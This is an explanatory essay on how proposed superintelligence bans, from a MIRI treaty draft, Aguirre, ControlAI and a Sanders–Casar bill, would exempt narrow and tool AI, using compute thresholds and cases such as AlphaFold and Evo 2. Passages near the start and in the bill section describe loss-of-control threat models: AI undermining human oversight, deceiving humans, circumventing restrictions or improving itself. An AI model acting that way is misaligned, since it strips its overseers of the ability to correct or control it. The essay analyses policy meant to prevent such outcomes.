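# Exemptions for narrow and tool AI under a ban on superintelligence

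## What would a superintelligence ban forbid, and what are narrow AI and tool AI?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No one has built it yet, but several leading AI companies say they aim to. A growing number of scientists, politicians and campaigners want governments to prohibit its development. They usually want useful AI to stay legal, including programs that predict protein shapes, screen scans for cancer or drive cars, and often the chatbots people already use every day. An exemption, or carve-out, is a provision that keeps a class of AI legal under a wider ban. Advocates tend to describe the exempt class as either narrow AI or tool AI. Narrow AI is competent only within one domain or family of tasks, however strong it is there. Tool AI answers or computes on request and leaves goals and decisions to people.

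They fear losing control of a system that is better than people at nearly everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A system would need the ability to undermine human oversight, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch problems in time. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet cause loss of control. By July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on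 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) described behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge for safety testing and an early warning.

Anthony Aguirre is more pessimistic than either group. He is a physicist who co-founded and directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that superhuman general AI would amount to a second species of intelligence, and that people would either give it power or lose power to it.

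His institute, the Future of Life Institute, organised the best-known call for a ban, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the statement's backers. It later passed 71,000 signatures. Its one-sentence operative text calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it.

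That sentence names only superintelligence. It has no exemption clause, list of permitted systems or technical threshold. A short paragraph of context above it praises "innovative AI tools" but does not exempt them. The same paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The definition differs slightly in the institute's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026, in a copy dated March 2026), which sets the threshold at "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and law but managed people badly might meet that threshold and still fall short of "essentially all".

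In September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A day later, Aguirre (2026, *Statement*) welcomed calls from world leaders at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, and pressed the leaders for practical solutions.

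### Narrow, general, tool and agent

"Narrow AI" and "tool AI" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A narrow system can do only a limited range of tasks, while a general-purpose model, usually a large language model, performs many unrelated ones. A tool leaves the decisions to its user, unlike an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Both distinctions are separate from how well a system does its work.

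AI systems combine these properties in different ways. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is narrow and superhuman. A chatbot is general, and it is a tool as long as a person reads its answers and decides what to do with them. A bot that bids in online auctions is a narrow agent because it can only bid and it spends its owner's money without asking for approval. A law that exempted "narrow AI" would therefore exempt the bidding bot but not the chatbot, and a law that exempted "tool AI" would do the reverse.

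Whether something counts as a tool also depends on how people set it up. The same chatbot begins to work as an agent when someone gives it a web browser and permission to buy things. How easily that happens is a large part of the dispute over tool exemptions. Even AlphaGo is harder to classify than it seems. Aguirre classifies it as narrow and "very controllable", but he also counts Go programs among "narrow superhuman agents". The second label is reasonable because such a program chooses move after move to win without anyone approving them, although it acts only within the game.

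Narrow AI is also hard to define. Bengio and colleagues define it as a system designed for one specific task "or a few very similar tasks", such as ranking search results or playing chess. Aguirre allows a "family of tasks" and adds a test of predictability. A chess program may find moves that no human would have foreseen, but it will only play chess. The developers of a general-purpose model may not foresee even what kinds of tasks it can do.

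These definitions sound similar but lead to different classifications of the most popular example in the debate. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, as narrow AI. Bengio and colleagues list a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to many other tasks, including predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind and designing cyclic peptides. The two classifications don't flatly contradict each other, since they concern different versions, but the reasoning Bengio and colleagues give applies to any model trained to predict protein structure. A lawyer could use it to argue that an exemption for "narrow AI" excludes the system its drafters most wanted to protect.

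A regulator also cannot tell whether a system is narrow from the task it was trained on. Some people have called language models narrow because they learn mainly from a single task, predicting the next piece of text. Aguirre calls this misleading, because predicting text well takes many different abilities.

Aguirre's definition of "Tool AI" is stricter than the everyday one. He means systems that combine narrow AI and general-purpose AI of roughly human ability under guaranteed control. People stay centrally involved in what the system does and make the important decisions. Where the system acts by itself, its makers must supply a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers do for other safety-critical machines.

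### Three properties and their overlap

Aguirre combines these distinctions in a diagram of three overlapping circles for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He claims that the danger is in the middle, where all three are high. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the web edition of his essay's ninth chapter, he places the least worrying systems where only one property is high.

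| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo | Low outside the game | Low | High |
| Superintelligence | High | High | High |

If a system lacks autonomy, a person still has to carry out whatever it suggests. If it lacks generality, it has no competence outside its field, and if it lacks intelligence, people can outthink it. Aguirre argues that a system with none of these weaknesses could replace people entirely. Under his scheme, systems that combine two of the three properties would stay legal, with what he calls major efforts to manage them. These include brilliant question-answerers that never act, superhuman specialists, and general systems no better than a typical human.

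He would also forbid more than the institute's statement covers. His ban would include what he calls full AGI (artificial general intelligence), a system that autonomously does essentially all human cognitive work at or above the level of top experts. He uses "superintelligence" for systems more capable than that.

Aguirre concedes in a footnote that the scheme has a weakness, because greatly increasing any one of the properties tends to increase the others. He thinks it may be especially hard to build an extremely capable and general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with deliberately limited planning ability, or building pure "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do, but he doesn't claim that either approach would work.

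This concession matters more than its place in a footnote suggests, because an exemption for systems with two high properties only works if something keeps the third one low. Self-driving cars are a mild example, also from Aguirre's notes, of how a narrow task can require breadth. Driving is nominally narrow, and fairly small systems do it fairly reliably, but doing it reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of how the world works.

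He also doesn't call the permitted systems safe. He writes that a tool is merely not inherently unsafe, more like a chainsaw than a pet tiger. The risks he lists for permitted AI include help with chemical weapons, impersonation and fraud, large-scale job losses and personalised manipulation, all of which would still need ordinary regulation after a ban.

None of the circles has a numerical threshold. Aguirre describes his categories as points along continuous spectra, which avoids false precision but gives an inspector little to measure. Computation is the quantity regulators can most easily count, and understanding what it measures requires a few engineering terms.

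### Weights, training and compute

Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine a neural network's output for a given input. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the network does well on its task. Post-training is further training after the main run, for example on specialist data or with rewards for good answers. Inference is using the trained network to produce an output. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and repeated steps without changing its weights. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses the term for everything in an agent that is fixed code or text, including the standing instructions and the code that runs tools when the model calls them.

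Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations. For a standard language model they use a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are roughly the same as weights, and a token is a word or part of one. The formula multiplies by six because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Running the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

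In March 2025, Aguirre put the training compute of the leading chatbots between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2 × 10^25. He notes that AlphaFold took roughly a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. A high compute limit would therefore appeal to anyone drafting a ban, because AlphaFold, the best-known scientific model, would fall far below it and no one would have to decide whether AlphaFold is narrow.

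But the formula covers only the main training run. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Aguirre estimates that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in a well-known test. If these rough figures are right, a single puzzle took at least five times as much computation as all of AlphaFold's training. Compute also measures effort rather than generality, since a large run can produce a specialist and a small model can be general.

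### Forbidding something that does not exist

The institute defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. An inspector could confirm that a system meets this definition only after a developer had built it, which is what a ban is supposed to prevent. So drafters have to forbid something that appears earlier, such as a training run above a certain size, a combination of properties or a line of research. Any such rule will also cover some systems that would never have become superintelligent, and drafters use exemptions to permit them.

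Critics raised this as soon as the statement appeared. The blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, relays in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* the policy analyst Dean Ball's objection that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". Ball was particularly worried about the condition that superintelligence stay banned until scientists agree it is safe, and did not see how existing research could continue in practice under such a rule. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

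Tegmark is right that people may support a goal before anyone has drafted the law, but his analogy with child labour laws is less useful for the drafting. Legislators who wrote those laws could observe children working in mills, set a minimum age, and raise it when it proved too low. Those drafting a ban on superintelligence can't refine their definition this way, because there is no superintelligence to inspect.

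The statement is short and supports very different readings. Ball feared that it threatened existing research. thezvi took it to forbid only actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence, leaving ordinary AI development alone. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, another signatory, said in a comment quoted by Hardin that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Each reading implies a different list of what stays legal, and the statement contains no such list. Legislators who want to enforce a ban have to write one, because they must define what they forbid before anyone has built it, and so must also specify what they allow.

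## How do the main proposals write their exemptions?

Four proposals are detailed enough to show what such a list could look like. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, have drafted an international agreement. Aguirre's essay proposes compute caps and liability rules. The campaign group ControlAI published its plan, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. In the US Congress, Sanders and the Texas congressman Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

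Only MIRI's draft has an ordinary legal exemption clause, which names permitted activities. The other three keep useful AI legal mostly by banning a category that their drafters expect to contain little of it, although Aguirre adds exemptions from liability. Much therefore depends on what the drafters measure, which can be training compute, a capability such as hacking, a property such as narrowness, or a system's purpose. All four proposals mix these measures, often using one to forbid systems and another to permit them.

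### A line drawn in compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

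*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from If Anyone Builds It, puts the same limits into treaty language and adds a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training, so a company couldn't use another 10^24 FLOP to improve an existing chatbot.

Four kinds of system are useful for testing these limits: a protein-structure predictor the size of AlphaFold, the large biology models ESM3 and Evo 2, self-driving car software, and a leading language model.

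AlphaFold's training used roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a fiftieth of what the drafts allow without approval. The treaty would also leave clusters unmonitored up to the equivalent of about 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so they could match AlphaFold's training compute in about three and a half hours, or seven at half speed. A university laboratory could therefore retrain a model of that size in a day without reporting it.

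The large biology models ESM3 and Evo 2 exceed the threshold of 10^24 FLOP, although neither can draft a contract or run a web browser. ESM3 generates proteins, and its developer, EvolutionaryScale, reported about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest version, which is only 7 per cent over the threshold. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, predicts and generates DNA. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, and the developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The usual rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives a total of about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

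Small language models can do a little of both, and many take too little compute to need an exemption. Training one with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly matching Meta's Llama 3 8B from 2024, takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so its developer would need approval but no exemption. Training one with a billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^21 FLOP and needs no approval. Under the compute limits alone, a laboratory could not train a new Evo 2, while anyone could train a weak chatbot that discusses law, cooking and programming.

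Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that setting the compute limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They don't present compute as a measure of generality. Their limit is just below the training compute of some capable general models. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A limit high enough to allow Evo 2 would be less than a factor of two below DeepSeek-R1, so there is little room to allow the biology models by raising the limit.

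Under the same compute limit, developers will also be able to train more capable systems as training methods improve. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models followed that trend, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 10^22 in five years, because 2.5^5 is roughly 98. General models as capable as those now at the ban line would then fall into the tier that needs no approval. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on AI algorithms.

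### MIRI's clause for cars and medicine

Article IV of the treaty draft provides a remedy for cases like Evo 2. It would let a new International Superintelligence Agency authorise "specific carveouts for activities such as safety evaluations, self‑driving vehicles, medical technology". A carve-out could let a developer exceed 10^24 FLOP under the agency's supervision. It could also create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

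Under this clause, a carmaker would be exempt only if the agency's Director-General judged the activity safe and two thirds of the Executive Council (ten of its fifteen members) voted for it. The words "such as" make the list open-ended, so the council could also accept weather forecasting or any other activity. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only two members, the United States and China, so either could presumably block an exemption.

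A purpose test is hard to apply to a model with several uses. EvolutionaryScale could plausibly call ESM3 medical technology, since many drugs are proteins. A team that wanted Evo 2 for crop breeding would have a harder time, even if it planned the same training run on the same data as a team that wanted the model for medicine. A hospital group could describe a very large general language model as medical technology if it intended to sell the model to doctors. The exemption's wording would not exclude such a model, so excluding it would depend on the Director-General's judgement about safety.

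For training runs below the ban threshold, the presumption of approval could matter a lot to ordinary companies. Suppose a firm wants to train a cancer-screening model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP. It must first report the run, including all the training code, and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The firm may proceed if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, but the agency can extend its review as often as it likes and pause a run that shows worrying abilities. A carve-out for medical technology would spare the firm much of this uncertainty.

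The rule is much harsher for a developer who exceeds the limits without permission. Article II of If Anyone Builds It provides that unauthorised development over the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors therefore do not have to prove what a developer intended, which would be hard across borders. But the definition makes no exception for a developer who can show a harmless aim, so the treaty would treat a laboratory that secretly trained a 2 × 10^24 FLOP genome model as a builder of superintelligence.

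The voting rules also favour caution. Where inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General can change the compute thresholds immediately. The change lasts thirty days, after which a simple majority of the council can keep it in force, whereas an exemption needs a two-thirds majority. Tightening the limits in an emergency would be considerably easier than exempting a useful project, which fits the drafters' view that being too lax would do much more harm than being too strict.

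### Aguirre's caps and safe harbours

*How to not build AGI*, the eighth chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a starting cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any model's output. It also proposes limiting how fast a system may run to 10^20 FLOP per second. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP per second with roughly 1,000 H100s, so this second cap corresponds to about 100,000 H100s working as one system. Developers would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

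The caps contain no exemption for narrow systems. An exemption is hardly necessary for now, since Evo 2 used less than 1/400 of the permitted training compute. The training cap also didn't affect any existing chatbot when Aguirre proposed it in March 2025, because nobody had yet trained a system with that much compute. The most capable models of late 2026 might be above or below the cap, and their developers seldom publish how much compute they used.

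Aguirre would use liability law to regulate systems below the caps, sorting them by his three properties of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Companies that create or host a system high in all three would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable for harm it causes even if nobody proves they were careless. Liability would also be joint and several, so every company responsible for the product would be liable, and they would have to settle the shares among themselves. In some cases executives could face personal criminal liability, and a judge could order a halt to activities that clearly endanger the public.

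A developer can avoid the stricter regime by making a safety case, a documented argument that the system is small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. If the case succeeds, the developer enters a legal safe harbour and faces only ordinary liability for fault. A weak but autonomous personal assistant could qualify, and so could a self-driving car, though existing vehicle regulation would still apply to it.

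Aguirre wants definitions for prohibited development to be "as crisp as possible", so he bases them on compute. He uses the vaguer terms "narrow" and "passive" in the rules for permitted systems, where he expects grey areas. Vagueness is less dangerous there than in a criminal ban, because a developer who loses a dispute over the terms usually faces higher damages rather than prison. The burden of proof falls on the developer, who knows most about the system.

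As regulators take over, Aguirre would convert the initial safe harbours into lighter duties under a licensing system. The lowest tier would require only notification, while the highest would require numerical guarantees of safety, security and control before development. Narrow systems would not always qualify for a low tier. Aguirre writes in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go higher "even if narrow and passive", which could affect future biology models. In another footnote, he recommends forbidding intrinsically dangerous projects, such as self-replicating systems and systems that can improve themselves autonomously.

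### ControlAI's four conditions

*A Narrow Path* bases its rules on what AI can do and what people use it for. It sets four conditions: no AI that improves other AI, no AI capable of breaking out of its environment, no unbounded AI, and a limit on general intelligence that keeps every system below superhuman level at general tasks. An unbounded system is roughly one whose makers cannot justify in advance any claims about what it will be unable to do.

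AI that meets all four conditions stays legal. AlphaFold should qualify without much trouble, and so should a driving system whose makers can show the limits of its behaviour. Evo 2's size would not count against it, but its developers would still have to bound its abilities, which seems harder for a model that writes new DNA than for one that predicts the shape of a known protein.

Leading language models would be affected most, because they come closest to the limit on general intelligence. A model that is legal while it writes accounting software might also break the first condition when someone asks it to write training code. Keep the Future Human describes ControlAI's plan as more centralised than Aguirre's own, with categorical prohibitions and a single international entity that all frontier development would go through. Aguirre endorses that plan too, but thinks it would take even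 more political will than his.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced the bill on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, unveiled it on 23 September. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

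The first meaning is much wider than the usual idea of superintelligence, because a system would qualify by equalling people in many fields without surpassing them in any. Press accounts of the bill itself describe a narrower definition. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gives it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. If those paraphrases are accurate, the sponsors narrowed the definition in the three weeks after the announcement.

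Without the phrase about easy modification, a company could train a superintelligent model, leave out a final round of post-training and argue that the model did not yet qualify. But the phrase also makes a model's legal status depend on what somebody else could do to it later, and the summary gives no measure of "easily", such as a cost or an amount of compute. This matters little for AlphaFold, because nobody could easily modify it to do a lawyer's work. The developer of a general model would find it much harder to know whether the ban applied.

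The bill would also pause development of "advanced" systems, which, according to Stan, are those trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the company would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

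Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs". The bill would not pause AlphaFold, ESM3 or Evo 2 today, because all three are below its compute threshold. But the sponsors' summary lists no exclusion for narrow systems, so medical and scientific models are exempt only if they stay below the threshold. A DNA model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is over the threshold, so its developers would have to stop work. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are general language models, but they would fall below the threshold.

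A second part of the ban applies to systems of any size. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include circumventing restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

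Reason argues that the list already outlaws leading models, because the sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. People could argue over whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

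On this reading, if the leading models already show a forbidden trait, they fall under the permanent ban, and a company could not wait for the pause to end and then apply for a charter. A court or the new department might read the list more leniently and apply the ban only to traits strong enough to lead to superintelligence. Developers who relied on that would be taking a serious risk. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, with prison terms of up to 20 years.

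The same list could also cover narrow systems. A small model that helped design a pathogen might meet the weapons criterion even if it could do nothing else. Read literally, a ban on systems that deceive humans covers a poker program that bluffs, and a ban on systems that modify their own functions could cover driving software that keeps retraining itself. The sponsors probably do not intend to imprison people for writing poker programs, and an explicit exclusion for narrow AI would exempt those programs. But it would also exempt the small pathogen model unless the drafters made an exception for it.

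Casar later proposed a smaller "skinny bill", in a November interview that Reason quotes, against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a law would need few exemptions for science or medicine, since cancer screening and protein prediction don't build AI. It would still have to distinguish AI that helps a programmer from AI that improves itself. The existing bill won't help much with that, since it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

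Other bills in Congress would regulate AI without a ban, and drafters of a ban could easily borrow their definitions. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would set up a federal evaluation programme, defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar threshold. The responsible Secretary could propose a new definition by rule. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, covers AI agents regardless of how much compute went into them. According to Common Dreams, it would direct a federal standards body to publish voluntary guidelines for deploying agents safely.

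### The four systems compared

The table applies each proposal to new training of the four systems. It excludes existing models, which MIRI's agreement would let people keep using.

| System | Scher and colleagues | Keep the Future Human | A Narrow Path | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold-class predictor | Free | Legal, with a safe harbour as narrow and passive | Legal if bounded | Below the pause threshold |
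| ESM3 and Evo 2 | Illegal without an exemption | Legal, perhaps in a higher risk tier | Legal if bounded | Below the pause threshold, but exposed to the weapons criterion |
| Driving system | Depends on compute, with an exemption available | Legal, with a safe harbour as narrow | Legal if bounded | Legal below 10^25 FLOP if it shows no precursor trait |
| Leading language model | Illegal | Legal below the caps, with strict liability if highly autonomous | Only through the international entity, and below superhuman level | Under the pause, and perhaps the permanent ban |

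MIRI's draft bans AI systems based on compute and exempts some based on their purpose. Aguirre also uses compute to decide what to ban, but he reduces liability for systems with certain properties. ControlAI's conditions depend on a combination of a system's capabilities, properties and use. Sanders and Casar ban systems based on capability and use compute to determine which others to pause.

These choices produce different mistakes. A compute limit is comparatively easy to check, but it blocks Evo 2 and lets small general models through. A capability test could identify a dangerous small model, but someone has to run it, and a vague test may also ban poker programs. Property tests come closest to what people mean by narrow AI and tool AI, but they depend heavily on how a developer describes the system and how well a regulator can check that description. A purpose test is the easiest to explain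 to voters, but it is also the easiest for an applicant to meet on paper.

Each proposal could allow a self-driving car, but for a different reason. MIRI's draft can exempt it because its purpose is driving, Aguirre's proposal because it does nothing else, ControlAI's because its makers can bound what it does, and the Sanders–Casar bill because it is small. Suppose a carmaker builds its next system on a general model that it trains from scratch with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so that the car can understand road signs, police gestures and spoken requests. The carmaker could still ask for MIRI's exemption, since the system's purpose hasn't changed. It would have a much weaker case for meeting the terms of Aguirre's safe harbour or ControlAI's bounds, and under the Sanders–Casar bill it would have to stop work until the new department had written its rules.

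## How much of AI's benefit comes from narrow systems?

The carmaker in that example wants a general model because it expects the car to drive better. Developers in medicine and science have similar reasons to choose general models, so the benefits lost under a narrow exemption depend on how much narrow systems can do. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre claims that tool AI can give humanity almost everything it wants without AGI. His tools include general models of roughly human ability, so he could be right even if a law that permitted only narrow AI would give up many of those benefits. One way to estimate how much narrow systems can do is to check which kind of model produced each of AI's best-documented benefits.

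### Proteins, weather and breast screening

AlphaFold is the usual example of a successful narrow system. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, which can take months or years for a single protein. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with another protein scientist.

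Weather forecasting doesn't need a general model either. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Remi Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepMind's GraphCast, which learned from about four decades of reconstructed weather records. GraphCast produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute, and it beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90 per cent of the measures the team compared. It still relies on conventional methods to estimate the current state of the atmosphere.

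The evidence is strongest for breast screening, because researchers tested AI there in a large randomised trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on 105,934 Swedish women. Half had ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. For the other half, software decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them spot suspicious areas. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Earlier results from the trial, summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

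The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a ratio of up to 1.20, so the trial established that screening with AI is not much worse, but not that it reduces interval cancers.

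The software is about as narrow as modern AI gets. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies it as Transpara 1.7.0. NICE, which advises England's health service, describes an earlier version in its briefing *Artificial intelligence in mammography* (2021). That version used convolutional neural networks, a standard design for recognising images, and was trained on more than a million scans.

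In each of these fields, people already knew what they wanted to predict and had spent decades collecting examples. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined experimentally. Narrow models are much harder to train for the many problems that have no such archive.

The best evidence is also skewed towards older technology. The Swedish trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published its main result more than three years later. Researchers have had far less time to produce evidence of this quality about general models.

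### The AI behind rentosertib

Rentosertib is an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive and usually fatal scarring of the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose which protein to block and then to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the two programs involved.

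The first program, PandaOmics, ranked possible targets using molecular data from patients' tissue, maps of how genes and proteins interact, and text from publications, grant applications and clinical trials. It includes generative pretrained transformers, the type of model behind chatbots, but these probably played a minor part in selecting the protein TNIK. Ren and colleagues credit TNIK's top ranking to scores that come mainly from biological networks and gene activity.

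The second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK. Insilico explains in Springer Nature Communities' *From Paper to Industrial-scale Platform* that no single generative model could produce new molecules that chemists could make and doctors could test. It therefore combined several generative models with many predictive ones, and rewarded the generative models for molecules with the desired properties. The first promising compounds bound tightly to TNIK, but liver tests showed that the body would clear them too quickly, so the team had to improve them. Rentosertib is mostly a product of narrow AI, but Insilico also used a general component that a strict law might force it to remove.

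The work took about 18 months from target to preclinical candidate. A 2026 review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, gives three to five years as typical. In an early trial, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity, more than the roughly 80 that doctors consider meaningful. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each dose group had only 18 patients and the placebo group 17, according to the medical news outlet AJMC.

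A much larger trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks. Insilico announced that the first of them received the drug in September 2026. The company expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028 and hopes for approval in September 2030 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the candidate stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

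Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so the whole process would take nearly eleven years. A superintelligence that designed the same molecule instantly would have saved 18 months. It might save more by choosing drugs less likely to fail, because a badly chosen target often goes unnoticed until phase 2 trials, years into the work.

### Mathematics and physics

The most famous mathematical results of 2026 came from general models. In September, OpenAI released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down after a finite time. This solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) credits the result to AI agents, meaning large language models with access to tools. It also lists the "dying percolation conjecture", a problem about random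 networks that has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Some of the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise.

Specialised systems can do serious mathematics too. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write proofs in Lean and, together with a geometry program, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Nobody knows whether a specialised prover with as much compute as a leading general model could have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But research problems often need ideas from distant parts of mathematics, so a model trained on nearly everything has an advantage.

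Chandra and colleagues tested a general model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 50 unpublished research calculations in physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. With web access and the ability to run code, the model solved 49 at an average cost of under $3. The researchers initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found mistakes in the experts' solutions. As recently as February 2025, Chung, Gao, Kvasiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, had found that language models could not solve most research-level problems.

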